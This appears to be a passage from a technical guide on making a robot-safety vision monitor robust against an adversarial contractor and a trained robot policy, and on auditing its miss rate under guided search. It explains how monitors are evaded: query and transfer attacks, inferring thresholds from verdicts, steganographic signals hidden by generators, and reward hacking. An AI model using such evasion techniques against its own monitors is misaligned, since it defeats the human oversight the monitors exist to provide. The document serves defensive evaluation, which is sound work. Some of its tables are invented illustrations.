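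If the contractor still has some motive to evade the monitor, the company can limit what each attempt reveals by adding random noise to the score. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the contractor wants to know whether a new prompt has improved the score by 0.02. Averaging 200 readings for each of the two scenes reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.01. That takes 400 queries, so a limit of 4,400 queries a month allows the contractor only 11 comparisons.

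An attacker with a larger query budget can average the noise away. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that instead shifts the scores in a consistent, misleading direction, which averaging does not correct. This defence held up better than two earlier ones when the attacker used whichever of two adaptive attacks was more effective.

None of this affects the 100,000 attempts that the contractor can make on a private copy of the encoder. Chen and colleagues' results show that an attack that makes no queries can still be very effective. Limiting feedback therefore works best when the company also fine-tunes the encoder privately, so that the contractor's copy only approximates it.

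### Training on variation from a generative model

The company can also use a generative model to train the monitor. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the norm ball in adversarial training with changes that a model G makes to an image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Here x is the original image, y is its label, and δ is a short list of settings, such as the amount and type of snow. Δ is the set of permitted settings. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is ordinary adversarial training.

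For rotations or background colours, a programmer can write G directly. For snow, the researchers trained an image-translation network called MUNIT on a set of clear images and a set of snowy ones. The images needed no labels, and the two sets didn't have to show the same scenes. In the trained model, eight numbers between 0 and 1 control how the snow looks.

The paper gives three ways to use G in training:

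- MRT-k draws k random settings for each image in a batch and trains on the draw with the highest total loss.
- MAT-k starts from one setting and takes k gradient steps towards a higher loss.
- MDA-k draws k random settings and trains on all the resulting images.

All three methods can also include the unaltered images in the loss. If three random lighting settings give a warehouse scene losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.7, MRT-3 trains on the version with a loss of 1.7, and MDA-3 trains on all three versions.

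One experiment used photographs of road signs with five levels of bad conditions. G learned from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier then trained with MRT-10 on labelled images at level 0. The two comparison classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled images at both levels. The table shows accuracy at level 5, the most severe.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded adversarial training | MRT-10 |
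|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Norm-bounded training helped a little with snow and haze but made results worse with rain and loss of colour. MRT-10 did best in all four conditions, although its generative model had been trained on only mild versions of them.

A model of snow or brightness can also be reused for new classes. In another experiment, G was trained on ten ImageNet classes, and the classifier was trained and tested on fifty others. MDA-3 raised accuracy on artificially brightened images from 26.9% to 53.0%, and on foggy ones from 8.7% to 24.6%. Combining two models helped when images had two changes at once, but accuracy could still be low. With fog and low contrast together, it rose from 8.4% to 23.2%.

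These tests did not search for the most damaging settings. They resemble the random runs in ImageNet-UA, where the ranking of the models reversed when such a search was used. Gradient search during training gave no clear benefit either. MAT came out ahead in only two of nine tests of reuse on new datasets. The results therefore support using this training against weather, worn-out lamps and new cameras more than against the contractor.

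For the warehouse, G could be the company's own world model, used to redraw a stored scene in dim light or with the worker in different clothes. The company must check that the worker is still in the path in each redrawn scene, since training on an empty aisle labelled "person" would teach the monitor to report people who aren't there. The method also protects only against changes that someone thought to include in G. Perceptual adversarial training doesn't require anyone to list the changes in advance, but it needs an original image and excludes conspicuous changes.

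### When pixel and colour robustness conflict

A company might want one monitor that withstands both faint pixel changes and larger changes of appearance. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) shows why training for both can produce poor results. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of how strongly each pixel affects the loss. A pixel change of size ε can raise the loss by about ε · ‖g‖, so pixel robustness requires a small g. Colour robustness requires a g that doesn't respond to any colour shift. To do its task, the model must also respond by at least some amount C along a direction u that separates the classes.

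With L2 distance, the smallest possible ‖g‖ is C/‖u‖. Adding the colour requirement changes the minimum to C/d, where d is the distance from u to the nearest pure colour shift. Suppose u is (3, 4), colour shifts lie along the first axis, and C is 20. The minimum is 20/5 = 4 without the colour requirement. With the requirement, the first component of g must be zero, so the minimum rises to 20/4 = 5, and a pixel change of the same small size can do 25% more damage. This first-order argument applies to small changes, but the conflict also appeared in experiments.

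Xie and colleagues trained several methods on the same seven attacks, two with pixel limits and five that alter colour. The table gives results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | ACE colour attack | Average over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 71.7% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
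| Average of the losses | 73.5% | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD, short for Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling, reduces the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. Pixel attacks mostly change fine detail, which appears at high spatial frequencies, while colour attacks change broad areas, which appear at low ones. During training, the method groups the known attacks by these frequency patterns. A small classifier predicts which group an image belongs to and sends it through layers trained for that group. With a single group, the average was 26.0%, so most of the gain came from the separation.

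TaFD also did well on a wider mix of attacks that included warped images and GPGD, which searches a generator's latent space. Its accuracy under GPGD was 41.4%, compared with 35.3% for training on the average loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, a ResNet-34 trained with TaFD averaged 12.2% accuracy across the original seven attacks, below the 14.1% for MNG.

An attacker might try to send an image through the wrong layers. Xie and colleagues tested this with attacks designed to fool the sorting classifier and the main classifier together. Some fooled the sorter almost every time, but accuracy fell no further. One explanation is that disguising a pixel attack as a colour attack weakens it. They also suggest that the two goals interfere during the search, in which case a better attack may be possible.

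All these attacks alter a given photograph, and TaFD looks for traces of the alteration. An image of a newly composed aisle is not an altered photograph, so it may contain no traces for TaFD to sort by. TaFD is suited to defending against an adversary who can both edit and recolour frames. The contractor in the specification can do neither directly, so the company should not give up accuracy to defend against those abilities.

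The company can choose an encoder trained on broader data without needing a list of attacks. SigLIP2's lead in the 2026 audit gives some support for this choice. As Zimmerli and colleagues' results suggest, the company should look for careful data selection rather than quantity, and it should test the encoder on its own scenes. A larger encoder takes more computation to run, which matters because the training loop alone produces 86 million frames a month. If computation grows in proportion to parameters, an encoder with 1,136 million parameters takes 2.7 times as much computation per frame as one with 428 million.

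### Adversaries limited only by the rules of Go

The company could go further by searching for evasions with the contractor's own controls, having judges confirm them, training the monitor on them and repeating the process. No one appears to have published such a loop for an embedding monitor, but researchers have tried one in the board game Go. The comparison is useful because an attacker in Go may play any legal move, so the defender cannot assume attacks will stay close to familiar games.

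In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how much it looks ahead), and it still worked at up to ten million. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

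KataGo's developer began adding attack positions to its practice games. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker without looking ahead. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer. The table shows the results for attackers trained or fine-tuned against each defended system. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same work.

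| Defended system | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", a new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
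| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring, and people found them no harder to counter than the original. The program had learned to handle particular rings without learning a general way to counter them.

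The defences made attacks require more computation. The 4% in the table is one attacker's best result at 4,096 visits, after 1,401 days of GPU time. Even so, several successful attacks used far less computation than the systems they beat. The gift attacker used 6% as much as its opponent, and the final attacker in the nine-round series used 26%.

Tseng and colleagues also found that, over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. A company that copies this approach should therefore expect to spend most of its computing budget on search. They suggest ways to find varied attacks with less computation, and defences that adapt while an adversary is still learning.

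A test against an old attacker can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the original attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% over 720 games, but they did not train a new attacker against their network. In Tseng and colleagues' study, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, yet a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

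Later results outside Go are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against a population of opponents made agents for the video game Street Fighter harder to exploit, but not unexploitable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a better result for a language model trained in a game against an attacker. The training focused on readable prompts and worked best against them. It cut the success rate of PAIR, an adaptive attack that writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of GCG, a different type of attack, from 61.6% to 25.3%.

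Go should be easier to defend than the warehouse. It has few legal moves, superhuman defenders and, as Tseng and colleagues argue, no basic conflict between playing well and playing robustly. But the Go attackers could play as many games as their computing budget allowed, while the contractor has only 4,400 tries a month on the real monitor. Retraining on confirmed evasions may still be worthwhile if finding the next one then takes more tries than the contractor has. The company can find out only by running a new search after each round of retraining.

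### Sending unfamiliar scenes to a person

A monitor with "review" as a third verdict might pass a scene only if the scene's embedding is close to those of scenes that staff have checked and the classifier is at least 95% confident that the path is clear. It would flag scenes that probably show a worker and send the rest to a person.

Reviewing 5% of the 34,400 scenes and sessions in the specification would take 57 hours a month if a reviewer watched each two-minute recording once. The company also needs a rule for when the review queue is full. If scenes pass automatically once reviewers run out of time, the contractor can use up that time by sending many odd but harmless scenes first. It is safer to keep unreviewed scenes out of training until someone has looked at them.

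Review should help most when the robot enters places unlike those in the monitor's training data. Suppose the monitor would wrongly pass 40 scenes that contain a worker, and 30 of them look unfamiliar enough to go to review. Reviewers who spot 90% of workers catch 27, leaving 13 misses. If a contractor learns to keep scenes close to familiar ones, perhaps only 5 of the 40 reach a reviewer, and about 35 are missed.

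The evidence gives some reason to expect the second outcome under search. In Chen and colleagues' query attack, the standard distance between real and attacked images hardly changed, so a check for unfamiliar embeddings might have flagged few of the attacked images. Although review is a good defence against drift, it is therefore doubtful against someone who knows how the monitor measures familiarity.

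### A second monitor that nobody trains against

A held-out monitor is one whose outputs never reach the generator, the agent or their training. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the main monitor. If the main monitor misses a share m of scenes with a worker, and the held-out monitor misses a share s of those missed scenes, then both miss a share m × s of all scenes with a worker.

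Suppose each monitor misses 1% of scenes. If their errors are independent, s is also 1%, and both miss 0.01% of scenes, or 10 in 100,000. If they share half their errors, s is 50%, and both miss 0.5%, or 500 in 100,000. Adding the second monitor then only halves the number of misses, instead of reducing it a hundredfold as it would if the errors were independent. A third monitor with the same blind spot would miss those 500 scenes too.

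Attack experiments suggest that different monitors' errors are far from independent. If the rates from Hu and colleagues' small test of CLIP models applied to the warehouse, a held-out CLIP monitor would let through 28 to 63 of every 100 evasions found against the main monitor. It would let through about one if the two monitors' errors were independent and its miss rate were 1%.

Models that differ more may share fewer errors. Dai and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-50 seldom carried over to a vision transformer. The company should therefore choose a second encoder with a different design and different training data, or use a depth sensor or a state check, which would share fewer causes of error with the first encoder. But low transfer can be misleading. In Go, the original attack rarely beat a vision transformer, but an attacker trained against that transformer found much the same weakness.

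So the second monitor has to stay out of the feedback loop, which limits how the company can use it. If the company uses it to remove scenes from the robot's training, its output affects what the robot learns. If the company refuses to pay for scenes it flags, the contractor gets feedback. Even restarting a bad training run passes on some information. Suppose every run produces evasions and the held-out monitor detects them nine times out of ten. A company that restarts after each alarm will need about ten runs, on average, to reach a bad one that the monitor misses, and will then accept it.

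The safest use of the second monitor is to check samples and alert staff, who then look for the cause and repair the main monitor. Letting the second monitor block scenes gives more immediate protection, but the company then needs another monitor to hold out. Blocking also adds false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless sessions would together flag 9.75% if those errors were independent, nearly twice the limit in the specification.

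### Where pixel robustness still helps

Norm-bounded robustness is most useful when a generator can learn to add faint pixel signals. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an early example, in which a pair of networks turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original photograph. The recovered photographs included details, such as marks on a roof, that nobody could see in the map. No one had asked for a hidden signal, but it was an easy way to earn the reward, so the first network learned to store these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that the second network learned to read.

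A world model could learn something similar if the company fine-tuned it to score well on the monitor. The easiest solution might be to add a pattern that makes the encoder embed an aisle with a worker as if it were clear. A robust encoder makes this harder. In Croce and colleagues' test, FARE stopped most of the pixel attacks that got past plain CLIP. But those attacks worked on one image at a time, and a trained generator might be better or worse at evading FARE.

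The generator may also evade the monitor with a change that people can see. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image generator when a vision-language model judged that a picture matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. A robust encoder would do little against that, because adding writing changes the picture far more than the norm ball of small pixel changes the encoder is built to withstand.

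Neither adversary in the specification can add precise pixel patterns, since the contractor writes prompts and the robot chooses actions. The company should choose a pixel-robust encoder if it lets the generator train on the monitor's score, or if someone can edit the frames. Otherwise, it should keep the score out of the generator's training and use whichever encoder misses fewer workers when tested on prompts found by search.

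### Costs and signs of failure

The company can start with the state check and the change in pay, which cost little and do not depend on the encoder. Each defence needs its own warning sign of failure, because a monitor that someone has learned to evade may still appear to work well.

| Defence | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| State check | A generator that follows a simulator, and control over its objects | People appear in frames where the simulator placed none |
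| Equal pay and less feedback | Honest contractors take longer to correct mistakes | The share of worker scenes that pass rises from week to week |
| Training on generated variation | With MRT-10, ten generated versions of each image at every pass, plus label checks | The monitor improves on the changes in G but not on others |
| Joint training with TaFD | Up to two-thirds more training time than with a single group | Gains against one kind of change bring losses against another |
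| Encoder with broader training data | More computation per frame, and a new classifier and threshold | Public test scores rise but the monitor misses the same warehouse scenes |
| Retraining on confirmed evasions | Repeated searches and human judges | Old attacks fail, but a new search succeeds as cheaply as before |
| Human review | About 57 hours a month at a 5% review rate | Reviewers find fewer workers, while audits of passed scenes find as many as before |
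| Held-out monitor | A second system to maintain, and extra false alarms if it blocks scenes | The two monitors disagree less often, but judges confirm as many evasions |
| Robust encoder | Lower accuracy on some unaltered images | Slight noise or compression changes many verdicts |

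## Measuring the miss rate under search and reporting it

A monitor's average miss rate on random scenes is the easiest figure to obtain, but it measures only how often the monitor fails when nobody is searching for failures.

### A clean audit of 3,000 scenes

Suppose the monitor misses a share p of scenes with a worker in the robot's path, and a searcher makes N independent tries, each of which produces such a scene. The monitor flags all of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one evasion is

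1 − (1 − p)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to attacks on language models. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 90 tries works is about 60%, although no single try has become more effective.

Now suppose the company audits 3,000 random scenes with a worker in the path, and the monitor flags every one. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a monitor with rare misses will often get through an audit of this size. The usual upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

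(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If an audit of n scenes finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. If it finds one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

At a miss rate of 0.1%, a searcher who tries 3,000 scenes has a 95% chance of finding at least one evasion. An auditor who draws 3,000 scenes has the same chance of finding a miss, so an audit that finds none gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but an audit of this size cannot show that.

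More generally, if the miss rate equals the bound, the probability that N tries all fail is 0.05^(N/n). The table applies this formula to the contractor, who has 4,400 tries a month on the real monitor.

| Scenes in a clean audit | Upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of an evasion in 4,400 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 36% |
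| 257,000 | 0.0012% | 5% |

The largest audit is feasible if a conventional simulator stores the worker's position, because then nobody has to watch the scenes. With a prompt-driven world model, each judge would have to watch more than 8,500 hours of video. Even a 5% chance each month gives a 46% chance of at least one occurrence over a year.

### Similar tries and unequal scenes

The formula overstates the chance of an evasion when the tries resemble one another. Suppose the contractor changes one word at a time, and the 3,000 resulting scenes fall into 30 groups of near-copies, with every scene in a group getting the same verdict. The scenes then count as only 30 independent tries, and at a miss rate of 0.1% the chance of an evasion is about 3%.

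Similar scenes weaken an audit in the same way. An audit that found no misses in those 30 groups would put the upper bound at 9.5%. An audit of 3,000 consecutive frames would be even weaker, since they cover little more than one two-minute session. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, recommends that testers report how varied their attempts were, because near-copies, independent samples and adaptive attacks produce different success curves.

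Miss rates also differ between scenes, so the chance of evasion depends on who chooses the scene. Suppose the monitor misses 0.2% of scenes in half the aisles and none in the other half, for an average of 0.1%. If the company assigns the contractor one aisle at random, the chance that at least one of 3,000 tries succeeds is about 50%. If the contractor can choose the aisle and knows which ones are weak, the chance is 99.8%.

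Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the first case, with a fixed list of harmful requests in place of aisles. They assume that each request has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many tries, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded at least once is about

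1 − C · N^(−α),

where C and α depend on how the success rates vary. This rises more slowly than the simple formula does at the average success rate, because the hardest requests are still left.

A short test can therefore predict the result of a longer one. If the search succeeds in a share s of aisles after n tries per aisle, the predicted share after N tries is 1 − (1 − s) · (n/N)^α. With success in 40% of aisles after 100 tries and α = 0.3, the predicted share after 1,000 tries is 70%. When Feng and colleagues predicted success at 1,000 tries from results at 100, they were off by less than two percentage points on average. Their method treats tries as independent, so it would probably underestimate the success of a searcher that learns from each try.

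### How much guidance helps

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in a billion cases. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next scene, so its chance of success can rise from one try to the next.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured the gain in simulation by searching for starting conditions that made a trained agent crash a car or let a humanoid body fall over. They trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, then ran the final agent on the starting conditions the predictor rated most dangerous. In the median case, finding a failure took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for driving, and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. By the formula, 33 random tries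 on the humanoid would have a 0.03% chance of finding a failure. The company could train a similar predictor on scenes that older versions of its monitor missed, but this works only if the new version fails in related ways.

The predictor can also reduce the number of tests needed to estimate the ordinary failure rate. The tester samples risky scenes more often, then weights each miss by the scene's probability under random sampling divided by its probability in the test. A miss in a type of scene that the test samples 50 times as often as random sampling would therefore counts as 1/50 of a miss. Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes with the predictor, and 11,000 without it, to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

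Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested image classifiers, which are closer to an embedding monitor. They trained the classifiers on rendered objects with random camera positions and lighting, then searched for errors within the same ranges. Starting from correctly classified images, the search found an error in 71% of cases by changing the camera and in 42% by changing the lighting. The average camera movement was only 1.83%. These classifiers got 58% to 82% of ordinary images right, so a good monitor should be harder to fool. But in a simpler task with artificial data, classifiers scored over 99% on random tests, and the search still found an error near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was extremely large.

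### An acceptance test in four stages

The company should fix its pass mark and search budgets before testing, so that nobody can stop the test when the results look good. It should start with the stage that needs the fewest resources, because a weak monitor may fail there and make the other stages unnecessary.

1. **Random scenes.** The tester draws scenes as ordinary use would produce them and measures both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.
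2. **Fixed transformations.** The tester takes scenes that the monitor flags and applies a set list of changes, such as haze, camera tilt and netting, at set strengths.
3. **Unguided search.** The tester uses the adversary's own controls and full budget, but chooses every scene without looking at earlier verdicts.
4. **Guided search.** Someone who knows the whole defence designs a search to defeat it. For the training loop, this means training several policies with the monitor in place and tracking how many worker scenes pass.

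Carlini and colleagues call the last stage adaptive evaluation and consider it the most important part of testing a defence. A standard attack with default settings is not enough, because its designers tuned it against older defences. If the monitor sends unfamiliar scenes to a reviewer, for example, the search should also favour scenes close to approved ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) shows that, for language-model agents, defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

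The contractor in the specification doesn't know the classifier or the threshold, but the company should be careful about relying on the contractor's ignorance. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A contractor who sees 4,400 verdicts a month may be able to estimate the threshold. The company should therefore run the guided search once with full knowledge and once with the contractor's knowledge. A large gap between the results means the monitor's safety depends on secrecy. In both runs, the tester should use only the controls the contractor has, since evading the monitor by editing pixels would not disprove a claim about prompts.

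One set of random scenes and one held-out monitor should stay unused until the end. If staff adjust the threshold every time they look at the test scenes, the monitor gradually overfits to those scenes, which a final run on unseen scenes will reveal. Testing the confirmed evasions on the held-out monitor shows how many exploit errors that both monitors share. Once the company has acted on the results, it needs new scenes for the next version.

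The company should also keep its old evasions and test new monitors against them. Brown and colleagues planned to admit a new defence to their contest only if it withstood every adversarial image already submitted. Such a test takes little effort and works as an entry condition, but it is a poor final test because it can miss remaining failures. When Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, they found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent could still fall.

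### Evasions against search budget

The company should plot the confirmed evasions from a search against the number of tries. A single search may be lucky, so the company should repeat it from different starting points. The table gives invented results for 20 unguided and 20 guided searches, each with the contractor's monthly budget, against a monitor that had passed the audit of 3,000 scenes.

| Tries per search | Unguided searches with an evasion | Total evasions, unguided | Guided searches with an evasion | Total evasions, guided |
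|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 20 | 1 | 2 of 20 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 of 20 | 6 | 13 of 20 | 41 |
| 2,200 | 10 of 20 | 13 | 18 of 20 | 210 |
| 4,400 | 15 of 20 | 26 | 20 of 20 | 940 |

The unguided results are consistent with a miss rate of about 0.03%. At that rate, 3,000 random scenes would contain no miss 41% of the time, so the clean audit was not surprising. Guidance makes little difference in the first 100 tries, but in the last 2,200 the guided searches find 730 evasions and the unguided ones find 13.

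Curves can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that did worse than another with one try did better with 15. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, similarly found that changing the L2 radius moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the pixel-robustness ranking. A company choosing between two monitors should compare them at the budget its adversary has.

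The tester should not hold back on private computation, because the contractor's limit of 4,400 tries applies only to the real monitor. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate no longer rises.

A monitor passes this stage if the guided searches fail often enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such searches would succeed, the company needs 59 independent searches without an evasion, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. That takes 259,600 scenes. The result applies only to the search method the tester used.

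### Weak tests and obscured gradients

A search can find nothing because the monitor is strong or because the search is weak. One common cause of a weak search is a defence that makes the gradient useless without removing the errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on it. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

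| Problem with the gradient | How it could arise in the warehouse monitor | How the tester can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | The monitor compresses each frame before encoding it | Compress the frame as usual, but compute the gradient as if compression changed nothing |
| Random | The monitor crops each frame at random | Average the gradient over many crops |
| Vanishing or exploding | A denoiser runs many steps before the encoder | Rewrite the input in terms of new variables, so that the gradient avoids the long chain of steps |

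Athalye and colleagues found no sign that norm-bounded adversarial training obscured gradients, and their attacks did not overturn its published results. That is reassuring for FARE and TeCoA, which use the same kind of training, but a monitor may add compression or random crops around the encoder, which could obscure gradients. The gradient also has to pass back through the generator's sampling steps, so a search can fail because of the generator even when the monitor has many blind spots.

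Athalye and colleagues list five signs of trouble, which translate to the warehouse as follows:

- A search with one step succeeds more often than a search with many.
- A search that sees only scores or verdicts beats one that uses gradients.
- The search fails even without limits. If the tester drops the requirement that a worker be present, success should be easy, because an empty aisle passes.
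- Random sampling finds evasions where the gradient search finds none.
- Giving the search more freedom, such as a wider range of lighting, does not increase its success.

Researchers sometimes miss these signs in their own published evaluations. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that *Sabre*, a defence against pixel attacks, appeared more accurate under a 100-step attack than under a one-step attack. Sabre's developers had run no adaptive attack, and fixing one line of their code was enough to break the defence.

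A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the checks even though its robustness comes mainly from obscured gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend a more direct check, which is to try any new attack on a model with a known weakness. The company could train a copy of its monitor to pass every scene with a purple lamp, then see whether the search finds the lamp.

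### What a report must state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the encoder, classifier, threshold and generator |
| Target property | The definition, who or what decided each case, and how many cases were unclear |
| Threat model | The adversary's goal, controls, knowledge, feedback and search budget |
| Ordinary performance | False alarms, and the share of scenes sent to review |
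| Random audit | Number of independent scenes, number of misses, and the upper bound |
| Search | Methods, settings, number of repeats, and whether each search stopped at its first success |
| Results under search | Confirmed evasions at several budgets fixed in advance, with confidence intervals |
| Checks on the search | Results for the five signs and for a monitor with a planted weakness |
| Final run | Results on the unseen scenes and the held-out monitor |
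| Limits | Controls, scenes and adversaries that the test left out |

The monitor's exact version matters because retraining can change the result even when the data and method stay the same. In one of Madan and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, the search found errors near 14% of the points that one network had classified correctly. When they retrained the network from new random starting weights, the average was 99%.

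A long search also gives a faulty judge many chances to report a false success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the language model Llama 2, 100 times each and without any attack. A keyword check counted at least one success for every request, while a stricter AI judge counted at least one for only half. The curve should therefore show only evasions confirmed by judges or stored positions.

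When the company uses several search methods, it should count an aisle as a failure if any of them succeeds there, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for individual images. Averaging the methods' results would understate the danger, because different aisles can have different weak points.

### Rewriting "the encoder is robust at 4/255"

This claim gives a radius but no norm, attack or success rate, and it describes the encoder when the company needs to know about the monitor. With the invented results above and a few more, the company could write:

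Version 12 of the monitor uses a FARE encoder and flags 4.6% of harmless sessions. On 3,000 unseen random scenes with a person in the robot's path, it missed none, so its miss rate on such scenes is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A 1,000-step search that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 got 9% of flagged frames past the monitor. A tester who knew the encoder, classifier and threshold then ran 20 searches of 4,400 scenes each, changing only the prompt and the random seed. All 20 found an evasion, 13 of them within 1,000 scenes. Stored positions and human judges confirmed 940 evasions, and another 85 cases were unclear. The held-out monitor also missed 410 of the 940. The test did not cover the robot's actions, edited frames or other generators.

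Based on the original claim, the company might have relied on the monitor against the contractor. Under the new claim, it can't do so if the contractor knows what the tester knew, since 20 successes in 20 searches imply a true success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. The company can still use the monitor to catch accidental misses in scenes like those in the audit. In the meantime, it can repeat the search with only the contractor's knowledge and test the training loop separately.
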